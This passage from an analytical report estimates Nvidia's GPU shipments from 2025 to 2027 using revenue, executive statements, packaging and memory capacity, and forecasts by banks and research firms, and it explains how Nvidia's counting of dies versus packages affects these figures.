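| B300 | 541,000 | 461,000–638,000 |
| B200 | 347,000 | 298,000–404,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 127,000 | 104,000–155,000 |
| H20 | 17,000 | 14,000–20,000 |

Nvidia had shipped more chips in the first quarter of 2025, about 1.21 million. Shipments of the H20 and the older Hoppers then fell, and Blackwell's growth made up for only part of the decline. H20 shipments fell from 362,000 to 17,000 after the export restrictions. Total computing power still rose by 40% over the same period.

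Duprey (2026), in *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing*, reports a later Epoch AI figure of 2,957,362 H100-equivalents shipped by Nvidia in the fourth quarter of 2025. This figure measures computing power, although the article calls it a unit volume. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the figure corresponds to roughly 1.2 million GPUs if the mix of chips was the same as in October. That would bring the total for the year to about 4.5 million GPUs.

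### The check against Nvidia's disclosure

In late 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million, counting the two dies in each package separately. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Hopper estimate is about 8% too high and the Blackwell estimate 15% too low. These errors nearly cancel, so the combined total is only about 2% below Nvidia's 7 million.

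The model agrees with Nvidia's Hopper figure partly because Epoch AI adjusted it to match, so the agreement is a weaker test than it appears. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which left the total almost unchanged. At SemiAnalysis' price of $24,000, the same revenue would imply about 5.1 million Hoppers, over a quarter more than Nvidia disclosed.

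Epoch AI didn't report a similar adjustment for Blackwell, and the model is less accurate for those chips. The upper bounds for every quarter add up to 2.97 million Blackwells, still slightly below Nvidia's figure. Since the true count is unlikely to be at the top of its range in every quarter, the confidence intervals for Blackwell are probably too narrow or centered too low.

Epoch AI offers several explanations, which can be tested against its own figures. Its estimated 3 million Blackwell chips represent about $100 billion in revenue, an average of about $33,000 per chip. That is at the bottom of the price range for the B200 and well below the range for the B300.

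- *Too many B300s in the mix.* Even if every Blackwell had been a B200 at $37,000, the revenue would cover only 2.7 million.
- *Cheaper chips sold outside racks.* These would lower the average price, but they would have to make up most sales to lower it to $33,000. Epoch AI itself believes that racks dominate.
- *Revenue assigned to the wrong generation.* The 300,000 extra Hoppers represent almost $9 billion. Moving that sum to Blackwell adds about 220,000 chips, which closes nearly half the gap.
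- *Blackwell prices that are too high.* After the $9 billion shift, prices would need to be about 8% lower to reach 3 million.

A combination of the last two seems most likely. Another Nvidia statement suggests that the model undercounts Blackwells. The company said that by April 2025 the largest cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week. At 72 GPUs per rack, a full quarter at that rate would use about 936,000 GPUs, but the model has only 651,000 Blackwells shipping between April and June. The comparison is loose because customers may have been installing chips that Nvidia shipped earlier, and the rate may not have lasted all quarter.

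Nvidia's Hopper revenue is a separate problem, because Epoch AI's estimate is higher than Huang's figure. Huang said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's split of compute revenue gives about $126 billion, or $31,500 each for 4 million chips. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would mean about 5 million chips, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million.

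Some possible explanations are too small to account for the difference alone. Software and cloud services would remove about $4 billion. L40 sales would have to total nearly $20 billion to explain the difference, but one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. Revenue from server parts explains little of it, since Huang's total should include that revenue too.

Combining these adjustments narrows the gap. If software accounts for $4 billion, two years of L40 sales for $5 billion, and Blackwell for $9 billion, Hopper revenue falls to $108 billion, or $27,000 for each of the 4 million chips. Huang could reasonably have rounded the total to $100 billion. This is only one possible combination, but it fits both of his figures without any large error in the model.

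### Extending the method to 2026

The same method gives a rough count of 1.2 million to 1.5 million GPUs for February to April 2026, with a central estimate of about 1.36 million. This assumes that 97% of the $60.4 billion in compute revenue was hardware, that all of the hardware revenue came from B300s, and that the price per GPU was between $38,000 and $49,000. If the model undercounts Blackwells by as much as it did through October 2025, the true figure would be about 1.6 million.

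The quarter from August to October is harder to estimate because revenue came from both Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion, including $20 billion from Vera Rubin systems. Compute made up 80% of data center revenue in the February-to-April quarter. Applying that share, and again removing 3% for software, leaves about $68 billion for Blackwell and $15.5 billion for Rubin. At $43,000 per Blackwell, shipments would be about 1.6 million.

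The Rubin count depends on the assumed price, and there is little evidence of Rubin prices so soon after launch. At $50,000 per GPU, $15.5 billion would buy 310,000, and at $70,000 it would buy 220,000. Total shipments would be about 1.9 million at the lower price and 1.8 million at the higher one, compared with 1.03 million in July to September 2025. Like the estimate for early 2026, these totals assume that Blackwell prices stayed the same.

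### From past sales to a forecast

Forecasting shipments requires expected revenue instead of reported revenue, along with assumptions about the future product mix and prices. Nvidia forecasts its revenue one quarter ahead. It expects $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. The outlook assumes no sales of data center compute to China, so any such sales would be extra.

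If data center sales stay at 93% of total revenue and the other shares don't change, Nvidia will earn about $94 billion from compute hardware that quarter. The table converts this revenue into chip counts using three invented assumptions about Rubin, and assigns the remaining revenue to B300s at $43,000 each.

| Rubin's share of compute revenue | Rubin price | Rubin GPUs | Blackwell GPUs | Total |
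|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $60,000 | 390,000 | 1.64 million | 2.03 million |
| 40% | $60,000 | 625,000 | 1.31 million | 1.93 million |
| 40% | $80,000 | 470,000 | 1.31 million | 1.78 million |

Nvidia's 3% margin of error on revenue would change these totals by about 60,000 chips, while the first and last rows differ by 250,000. So even one quarter ahead, the assumptions about Rubin matter more than uncertainty about revenue.

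Forecasts for a full year have less data to draw on. GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026* reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts the company had visibility into "half a trillion dollars" of Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. To use that figure for 2026, a forecaster has to subtract revenue from Blackwells sold in 2025, decide whether the total includes networking, and split the remainder between the two generations.

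Another option is to extrapolate from past growth. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That trend covers all the makers in the database, so converting it to Nvidia GPUs requires assumptions about Nvidia's market share and the performance of its next chips.

Future prices may not follow past ones either. Shilov reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027. Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% in the previous quarter to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January. A forecaster who estimates a chip's price from its production cost would get a price about 14% higher with the old margin than with the new one, and would therefore estimate about 12% fewer chips from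 the same revenue.

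## Nvidia's own shipment figures and its change in what counts as a GPU

Nvidia doesn't publish annual GPU shipments, but since March 2025 its executives have given several totals and outlooks at conferences and on earnings calls. The two from 2025 included GPU counts, while those from 2026 are in dollars or growth rates, which are harder to convert into shipments.

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
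| March 2025 | The four largest US clouds: 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024, 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs "so far" in 2025 |
| October 2025 | 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells shipped; 20 million Blackwells and Rubins, worth $500 billion, by the end of 2026 |
| March 2026 | At least $1 trillion in revenue from Blackwell and Rubin from 2025 through 2027 |
| August 2026 | Revenue growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028 |
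| September 2026 | Chip sales to roughly double in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Revenue growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028 |

### The March 2025 comparison

Jensen Huang presented the first figures at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference. The slides (Nvidia, 2025) compare 1.3 million Hoppers with 3.6 million Blackwells. In the transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC 2025* (2025), Huang said that the four buyers were Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and that the chart left out AI companies, startups and other businesses.

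Omdia's 2024 total for the same four companies was a quarter lower than Nvidia's Hopper figure, which suggests that Omdia undercounted these buyers. Nvidia's figure is about half of Epoch AI's estimate of H100 and H200 shipments that year, in line with cloud providers' share of Nvidia's data center revenue.

The Blackwell figure probably describes orders. Huang said in the same speech that Blackwell had "just started shipping", and Epoch AI estimates that fewer than 1 million packages had shipped to all customers by the end of that month. Forrester's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025) interpreted the figure as planned purchases for 2025, while Automotive Dive (2025) reported that Nvidia had already sold the chips and that sales were nearly triple Hopper's. If Forrester is right, the chart compared a full year of Hopper purchases with Blackwell orders that customers could still postpone.

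The growth rate also depends on what counts as a GPU. A note on the slide read "2-GPUs per Chip", so the 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs were individual dies, in 1.8 million packages. A Hopper package has only one compute die. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per package, the Blackwell packages are equivalent to about 4.5 million H100s.

| Measure | Hopper, 2024 | Blackwell, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
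| Dies | 1.3 million | 3.6 million | 2.8 |
| Packages | 1.3 million | 1.8 million | 1.4 |
| H100-equivalents | 1.3 million | 4.5 million | 3.5 |

Nvidia's comparison counted dies consistently, which an analyst would need to estimate wafer demand. But a reader who took it as a count of finished chips would think purchases had nearly tripled, when they had risen by about 40%. Peak computing power grew faster than either count.

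Figures for the largest clouds can also miss much of the market's growth. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's data center revenue was $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer. Revenue from the second group had grown by 195% in a year, accounting for more than half of the increase in data center revenue.

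### From packages to dies and back

Until March 2025, Nvidia counted a two-die Blackwell package as one GPU, so it named a rack with 72 packages the NVL72. Huang told the conference that this "was wrong" because it made the systems' names confusing. From then on, Nvidia would count each die as a GPU. It would keep the existing Blackwell names but use the new count to name later racks.

| Rack | Name in March 2025 | Packages | Dies per package | Total dies |
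|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | NVL72 | 72 | 2 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin | NVL144 | 72 | 2 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra | NVL576 | 144 | 4 | 576 |

The change from NVL72 to NVL144 therefore added no packages. Nvidia rated the Vera Rubin rack at 3.6 exaflops and each package at 50 petaflops, which confirms that the rack has 72 packages.

Nvidia used both conventions in the same presentation. One slide listed "72 Blackwell GPUs" in a rack. Another compared two 100-megawatt data centers, one with 45,000 Hopper "GPU dies" and the other with 85,000 Blackwell dies in 600 racks. At 72 packages per rack, the Blackwell data center had 43,200 packages, slightly fewer than the Hopper one, but almost twice as many dies.

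Nvidia was still counting GPUs inconsistently in October 2025. In *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), a transcript of Huang's speech in Washington, Huang counted dies when giving total shipments but said the Blackwell rack had 72 GPUs. He also described one Rubin server tray as holding "four Rubin packages, or eight Rubin GPUs".

Nvidia later returned to counting packages in its rack names, calling its new system Vera Rubin NVL72 when it announced its results in November 2026. The meaning of "GPU" can still be unclear elsewhere. For example, *Nvidia Expects Chip Sales to Double in 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reported that Amazon's cloud division would deploy another 2 million GPUs through fiscal 2029, which could mean 2 million packages or 1 million, depending on the definition.

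Rubin Ultra could increase the difference between package counts and GPU counts. Nvidia planned to launch it in the second half of 2027 with four compute dies per package, so one million packages would count as four million GPUs under the March 2025 rule. A forecaster who compared that GPU count with a package count for 2026 would overstate growth.

### The October 2025 outlook

In the October speech that gave the Hopper and Blackwell totals used in Epoch AI's check, Huang also said he expected Nvidia to ship 20 million Blackwells and Rubins by the end of 2026, including the 6 million Blackwells already shipped, for half a trillion dollars in revenue. Like the totals, this outlook excluded China.

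Huang called the $500 billion "cumulative" but then seemed to assign all of it to the next five quarters, which left some doubt about the period it covered. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) described it as a total that included Blackwells already shipped. Kress later described it the same way, counting from the start of 2025. If the $500 billion had covered only the 14 million dies still to come, revenue would have been about $71,000 per package, which looks too high for a period in which Nvidia would mostly sell Blackwells.

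With the cumulative total, the correction for dies works out as follows:

| | Hopper | Blackwell and Rubin, through 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 billion | $500 billion | 5 |
| Dies | 4 million | 20 million | 5 |
| Packages | 4 million | 10 million | 2.5 |
| Revenue per die | $25,000 | $25,000 | 1 |
| Revenue per package | $25,000 | $50,000 | 2 |

Press reports such as Sun (2025) compare 20 million directly with 4 million, which suggests five times as many chips at the same price. Nvidia expected to ship 2.5 times as many packages, with twice the revenue from each. The table can also be used as a rough test of future statements. A figure near $25,000 per Blackwell or Rubin "GPU" probably means that Nvidia has counted dies.

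Huang didn't say whether the $500 billion included networking, but the price per package suggests that it did. If it didn't, the average package would cost $50,000, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range for a B300 ($49,000), even though the total includes cheaper B200s. Removing 18% for networking gives $41,000, which is between Epoch AI's central prices for the two chips. A high price for Rubin could explain part of the difference, but Nvidia expected to sell Rubins only in the last months of the period.

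Later results support the same reading. Nvidia's data center revenue from February 2025 to October 2026 was about $466 billion, and its outlook for the following quarter implies another $83 billion by the end of December. Subtracting about $30 billion for Hoppers and their networking leaves about $520 billion, slightly more than Huang had forecast. Without networking, the total would be only about $420 billion.

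Shipments also appear close to the outlook. Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell packages by October 2025 and probably shipped another 800,000 by the end of the year, leaving about 6.2 million of the outlook for 2026. Dividing revenue by assumed prices gives about 6.5 million Blackwells and Rubins for 2026, if Nvidia meets its guidance for the last quarter. Because the prices are assumed, this is a weak test of the unit forecast. If the method undercounts Blackwells by 15%, as it did through October 2025, the total for 2026 would be about 7.6 million.

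### Outlooks in dollars

At the next GTC, in March 2026, Huang raised the outlook to at least $1 trillion. In a blog post, Nvidia (2026) described the figure as revenue from 2025 through 2027. In a brochure of conference highlights, Nvidia (2026) described it as "visibility" into demand and said it covered only Blackwell and Rubin. Kaohoon International's *Nvidia Eyes $1 Trillion in Top Two Chip Orders Through 2027* (2026) called it orders. These terms aren't interchangeable, because a customer can plan a purchase without signing a contract, and a signed order becomes revenue only after delivery.

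Much of the increase came from adding 2027. If Blackwell and Rubin bring in about $520 billion by the end of 2026, a total of $1 trillion leaves $480 billion for 2027. Nvidia's growth guidance now implies much more. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026), the company attributed its higher forecast to rising demand and more support from suppliers.

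Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, based on its results so far and its guidance for the last quarter. Growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $742 billion. If data centers keep their 93% share, they would account for $690 billion, over 40% more than the March outlook left for 2027. The $1 trillion was a minimum, and by November it was no longer a useful central forecast.

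Fiscal 2027 has an extra week, so 75% growth for the year means about 78% growth in revenue per week.

A forecaster still has to estimate networking's share of data center revenue to convert that revenue into GPUs. The share was 11% in fiscal 2025 and 20% in the quarter to April 2026. If it rose from 20% to 25% in fiscal 2028, a 75% increase in data center revenue would mean a 64% increase in compute revenue.

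Prices are likely to rise too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, reported that Nvidia's biggest customers had been told to expect the increase from early 2027 because of memory costs. The increase may reach Nvidia's revenue gradually. 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화*, explained that Nvidia could pass on higher costs in new orders but would struggle to do so in orders with agreed prices. Nvidia expects the higher prices to lift its gross margin to 72% or 73% in fiscal 2028, up from between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January.

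The move from Blackwell to Rubin should raise average revenue per GPU by more than the price increase alone. The table shows how many more packages Nvidia would ship if compute revenue grew by 75%, using illustrative price changes.

| Change in compute revenue per package | Growth in packages |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| +15% | 52% |
| +40% | 25% |
| +60% | 9% |

Huang said in September that chip sales would roughly double in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. Duprey interpreted his statement as a forecast for both shipments and sales. But if packages doubled while compute revenue grew by 75%, revenue per package would fall by an eighth, just as Nvidia was introducing a more expensive chip and raising prices.

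Kress's comments on the August earnings call suggest another explanation. She said customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling next year" but called Nvidia's own forecast of about 70% "a supply-constrained outlook". The doubling was probably what customers wanted to buy, and the lower figure was what Nvidia expected it could supply. If so, a shipment forecast should start from the guidance of 75%, with an allowance for higher prices, rather than from a doubling of units.

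### Revenue per gigawatt

Nvidia also measures its market by the electrical power of the data centers that use its systems. Duprey reported that Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt would rise from $25 billion with Blackwell to about $40 billion with Rubin. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments of about 12 gigawatts would therefore be worth $300 billion to Nvidia with Blackwell systems and $480 billion with Rubin.

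With this 60% increase, revenue can grow quickly with little growth in power. If Nvidia sold only Blackwell systems in one year and only Rubin systems in the next, 75% more revenue would mean only 9% more gigawatts. The actual gap between revenue growth and power growth should be smaller, because Nvidia is already selling Rubin systems in fiscal 2027 and may still sell Blackwell systems in fiscal 2028.

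A GPU count also requires the number of racks per gigawatt. Nvidia's March 2025 example of 600 Blackwell racks in 100 megawatts implies 6,000 racks, or 432,000 packages, per gigawatt. At $25 billion per gigawatt, that comes to about $58,000 per package, including networking and other equipment.

The evidence on Rubin conflicts. In October 2025, Huang estimated aloud that a gigawatt would support 8,000 to 9,000 racks. That would mean 576,000 to 648,000 packages, with revenue of $62,000 to $69,000 per package. But a Rubin rack would then need less power than the Blackwell racks in the March example, which seems unlikely for a much faster system. With 6,000 racks, revenue would be about $93,000 per package.

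These figures are too far apart to support a precise shipment forecast. One gigawatt of Rubin systems could contain 432,000 packages or 50% more, depending on which of Nvidia's examples the forecaster uses. Part of the gap may come from whether "a gigawatt" includes power for cooling and other parts of the building.

Compute per gigawatt should rise faster than revenue. In March 2025, Nvidia planned for a Vera Rubin rack to have 3.3 times the 8-bit computing speed of a Blackwell Ultra rack with the same number of packages. Even if Rubin racks used 50% more power, a gigawatt of them would provide about 2.2 times as much peak compute.

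### How far to trust company guidance

Nvidia's recent forecasts have been fairly accurate. It expected revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to October 2026 and reported $115.8 billion, 7% more. It also expected Vera Rubin to provide about a fifth of data center revenue, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* converted to nearly $20 billion. Actual Rubin sales were $20 billion. Nvidia had scheduled Rubin for the second half of 2026 and shipped the first racks for revenue on time, in August.

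A chip maker's targets can also be far too high, as Intel's were for its Gaudi accelerators. Intel expected about $500 million in Gaudi revenue in 2024 but told investors that October that it would miss the target. Press reports put its 2025 shipment goal at 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips, down from an earlier goal. Intel also recorded charges for unsold Gaudi inventory. Unlike Nvidia, which had more demand than it could supply, Intel still had to win customers.

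Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts. Nvidia would be unlikely to take on such large obligations if it doubted its sales outlook. But the commitments cover several years and include components other than memory, so they don't show how many GPUs it will ship in 2027.

Nvidia helps finance some of the demand for its GPUs, so customers' orders are less independent of Nvidia than they appear. Duprey reported that Nvidia had made guarantees of up to $108.5 billion for AI cloud partners. Nvidia also expected financing arrangements with firms such as BlackRock and Goldman Sachs to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. If lenders withdrew or AI clouds failed to find tenants, customers might delay purchases and Nvidia might have to pay on its guarantees.

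Nvidia has a legal reason to be careful about what it says, particularly about past results. US securities law allows investors to sue over misleading statements, but it protects many forecasts that come with adequate warnings about risk. Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwells therefore deserves more trust than the company's expectation that it would ship 20 million.

Government decisions can make even a well-supported forecast wrong, as the H20 restrictions did. Nvidia leaves China out of its quarterly guidance, which limits this risk, but new export rules could still affect its sales elsewhere.

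Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and the board reinstated him ten days later while an independent investigation continued. On December 1, Kress reaffirmed November's 75% growth forecast, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). Nvidia had still not filed its detailed report for the October quarter, so investors had to judge the forecast from the earnings release and executives' comments.

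## Bank and market-research forecasts of Nvidia's Rubin shipments

Because Nvidia gives most of its outlooks in dollars, banks and market-research firms forecast its unit shipments from the supply chain. They estimate how many GPUs TSMC can package in a year, then check whether there will be enough memory and other parts. Most of their forecasts for 2026 put Nvidia's total at 7 million to 8.5 million GPUs. Their Rubin forecasts varied far more. In 2025 JP Morgan expected 5.7 million Rubins in 2026, while in November 2026 Nomura expected 1.63 million.

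### From packaging capacity to GPUs

For Nvidia alone, the packaging calculation needs one more factor, the company's share of the wafers:

GPUs = CoWoS wafers per year × Nvidia's share × packages per wafer × packaging yield

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so analysts rely on estimates for the end of each year. Epoch AI uses 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. If capacity grew steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, from 70,000 to 100,000, it would average 85,000 wafers a month, or 1.02 million in 2026.

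If GPUs are sold eight weeks after they enter packaging, those sold in 2026 entered packaging between early November 2025 and early November 2026. Capacity was a little lower over that period than over calendar 2026, so the total falls by 5%, to about 965,000 wafers.

The investment bank KeyBanc estimated in April 2026 that Nvidia would get 650,000 of 1.02 million wafers that year, or 64%. According to Zhitong's *KeyBanc* (2026), a news summary of the bank's report, this was 76% more than in 2025. That implies about 369,000 wafers for 2025, close to the 377,000 that Epoch AI calculated from Nvidia's sales and inventory.

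The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer, the base layer under the dies and memory. 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors* gives a maximum of 2,831 square millimeters for the type of interposer used in the B200. If the interposers are square and the outer 3 millimeters of the wafer are unusable, 16 of that size fit on a wafer in a regular grid.

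Rubin's interposer is probably larger. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's unannounced R100 AI GPUs reportedly coming in late 2025* cited analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's early estimate of about four reticles, or about 3,300 square millimeters. A reticle is the largest area that a chipmaking machine can expose at once. Twelve interposers of that size fit on a wafer. Nvidia had not finalized the design at the time. TSMC now mass-produces packages of 5.5 reticles, according to chippub (2026), and only nine of those would fit on a wafer.

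Packaging yield matters less. Epoch AI assumes 95% to 99% for the older form of CoWoS and slightly less for the newer form used in Blackwell. TSMC said in August 2026 that its yield for 5.5-reticle packages was above 98%. The table uses 95%.

| Mix of GPUs | Packages per wafer | GPUs from 650,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| All Blackwell | 16 | 9.9 million |
| 80% Blackwell, 20% Rubin | 15 | 9.3 million |
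| All Rubin, four reticles | 12 | 7.4 million |
| All Rubin, 5.5 reticles | 9 | 5.6 million |

KeyBanc's own count was lower than the second row, at 5.5 million to 6 million Blackwells, 1.5 million Rubins and 1 million Hoppers. That makes 8 million to 8.5 million GPUs, or 12 to 13 per wafer. The difference is probably due to other Nvidia chips that need the same packaging. At 16 Blackwells or 12 Rubins per wafer, the Blackwells and Rubins would use about 510,000 wafers. The Hoppers, which are smaller than Blackwells, would use no more than 66,000, leaving about 75,000 wafers.

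Morgan Stanley estimated a similar number of wafers for Nvidia in 2026, 595,000, but expected some of them to go to other products, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). Two other packaging companies, Amkor and ASE, would handle about 80,000 of the wafers to help meet demand for products including the Vera central processor and car chips.

The Swiss bank UBS forecast more wafers than KeyBanc but fewer GPUs. Zuhair (2025), in *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*, reported 678,000 wafers and 7.4 million GPUs for 2026, or 10.9 GPUs per wafer. Setting aside 80,000 wafers for other chips raises this to 12.4. At 12 Rubins per wafer, about 70% of the GPUs would have to be Rubins to give that average, but UBS described Blackwell as the main source of demand. At nine per wafer, a Rubin share of about 30% would be enough,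 which fits that description better. KeyBanc's GPU count was higher because it included a million of the smaller Hoppers and relatively few Rubins.

| Forecast for 2026 | Wafers for Nvidia | Nvidia GPUs | GPUs per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, July 2025 | 595,000 | 5.4 million | 9.1 |
| JP Morgan, 2025 | | 7.5 million | |
| UBS, 2025 | 678,000 | 7.4 million | 10.9 |
| KeyBanc, April 2026 | 650,000 | 8.0–8.5 million | 12.3–13.1 |
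| DIGITIMES, October 2026 | | About 7.7 million | |

The JP Morgan total leaves out Hoppers. The last row is derived from *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) by the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, which forecast 9.096 million Nvidia units for 2027, up 18.2%. The derived 2026 total is close to the 7.6 million Blackwells and Rubins that Nvidia's revenue implies for that year after a correction for the usual undercount of Blackwells. KeyBanc's total is also close if it measures production, because the eight-week lag would make sales about 5% lower than production.

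Similar wafer forecasts can be based on different estimates for the previous year. UBS expected 678,000 wafers in 2026, almost 40% more than in 2025, so it must have assumed about 485,000 for 2025. That is over 100,000 more than KeyBanc's or Epoch AI's figure. Applying UBS's growth rate to Epoch AI's count for 2025 would give only about 530,000 wafers for 2026.

Capacity plans also change. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which is below the bottom of the range that Epoch AI now uses. The same forecast gave a world total of 1.313 million wafers for 2026, including similar packaging processes at other companies. Using that total for TSMC alone would overstate supply by more than a quarter.

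A count based on CoWoS also leaves out Nvidia's Groq 3 LPUs, chips designed to run trained AI models. Samsung makes them without CoWoS, according to *GTC 2026*, a research note from the bank Nomura (Jeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). KeyBanc expected Nvidia to ship 1,000 to 2,000 LPU racks in 2026. At 256 chips per rack, that would add roughly 250,000 to 500,000 units to any forecast that counts all of Nvidia's AI chips.

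### Memory and unsold stock

Packaging capacity sets the limit only if TSMC has enough memory to put in the packages. Epoch AI measures the supply of high-bandwidth memory in dollars, so converting it to GPUs requires a price:

GPUs = HBM spending × packaging yield ÷ (gigabytes per GPU × price per gigabyte)

The world HBM market was worth about $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or $45 billion at an annual rate. Nvidia used 69% of the supply in 2025, and the same share of the annualized market would be $31 billion. At $15 per gigabyte, the 288 gigabytes in a B300 cost about $4,300, so $31 billion would buy enough memory for 6.8 million B300s after packaging losses. This is far below the 9.9 million Blackwells that packaging would allow.

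The result depends heavily on the price. At $10 per gigabyte, the same money would buy memory for 10.2 million GPUs, and at $20 for 5.1 million. Rising prices can also be mistaken for rising supply, because they increase HBM revenue even if memory makers don't produce more chips. An analyst who uses this method for 2026 or 2027 needs to forecast both memory prices and revenue.

Nomura makes a simpler adjustment for missing parts. 杨 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%* that the bank forecasts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 2 million wafers in 2027 and 2.6 million in 2028. Nomura expects shortages of memory, central processors, circuit boards and substrates to limit output to 1.81 million and 2.34 million wafers, about 10% below capacity in both years.

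Compute dies were not a major limit in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 10% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity that year. Die supply may be tighter for Rubin, because its dies come from TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which is newer than the one used for Blackwell. According to a report citing TrendForce, another Taiwanese research firm, AI would take 36% of 3-nanometer capacity in 2026. Nvidia can move packaging capacity from Rubin to Blackwell fairly easily, but it then needs more dies from the older process.

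Changes in inventory also separate shipments from production:

Shipments = production − increase in inventory

The largest known example of unsold stock is the about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia held at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia added 45% of them in the third quarter of 2025 and most of the rest earlier that year. If Nvidia sold all of them in 2026, that year's shipments would exceed production by almost a tenth.

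KeyBanc's forecast of 1 million Hoppers for 2026 may include some of this stock. If it does, Nvidia would need fewer new wafers for Hoppers and could package more Blackwells. However, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) lowered Hopper's expected share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments from 10% to 7%, because US and Chinese policy made H200 deliveries uncertain.

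Nvidia also has many unfinished chips at any time. In January 2026, its work in process was worth $8.8 billion at cost. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs. At about $6,400 per B200, the GPU share of work in process equals the production cost of roughly 1 million Blackwells. This stock doesn't affect annual shipments if its size stays constant, but if it grows by half during the year, shipments fall about half a million GPUs short of production.

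### How the Rubin forecast fell

JP Morgan expected Nvidia to ship more Rubin than Blackwell GPUs in 2026. TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025* (2025) reported that the bank expected Blackwell shipments to fall from 5.2 million in 2025 to 1.8 million in 2026, while Rubin shipments reached 5.7 million. Nvidia actually shipped about 3.8 million Blackwells in 2025, based on its statement in October of that year, so the bank's 2025 Blackwell forecast was about 37% too high.

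| Forecast | Rubins in 2026 | Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan, 2025 | 5.7 million | 76%, without Hoppers |
| Morgan Stanley, July 2025 | 2.4 million | 44% |
| KeyBanc, before April 2026 | 2 million | |
| TrendForce, before April 2026 | | 29% |
| KeyBanc, April 2026 | 1.5 million | 18% |
| TrendForce, April 2026 | | 22% |
| Nomura, before November 2026 | 2.02 million | |
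| Nomura, November 2026 | 1.63 million | |

Delays explain only part of the fall from 5.7 million to 1.63 million. Morgan Stanley was already forecasting 2.4 million in July 2025, so JP Morgan's forecast was much more optimistic than at least one other from the same year. The cuts that can be measured within a single firm's forecasts are smaller, with KeyBanc cutting its Rubin estimate by 25% and Nomura by 19%. TrendForce's two shares, combined with its growth forecasts, also imply a cut of about 25%.

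Nomura's cut in November was partly a late adjustment, since KeyBanc had already held its forecast at 1.5 million for seven months. Even after the cut, Nomura's forecast was slightly higher than KeyBanc's.

The sources also differ in quality. The press got the JP Morgan and UBS figures from posts on X by an account called Jukan, so definitions and conditions in the original notes may be missing. TweakTown also reported that JP Morgan expected no growth in Nvidia's AI GPU shipments in 2026. That would require Nvidia to have shipped about 2.3 million Hoppers in 2025, but Epoch AI's figures suggest about 1.3 million. KeyBanc's forecast is better documented, because LaPedus quotes the April note at length in *Foundryecosystem Report*. TrendForce published its own forecast. Nomura's March 2026 research note is available in the bank's own words, while its November figures come from news reports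 that agree on the main numbers.

### Dies, packages and the date of sale

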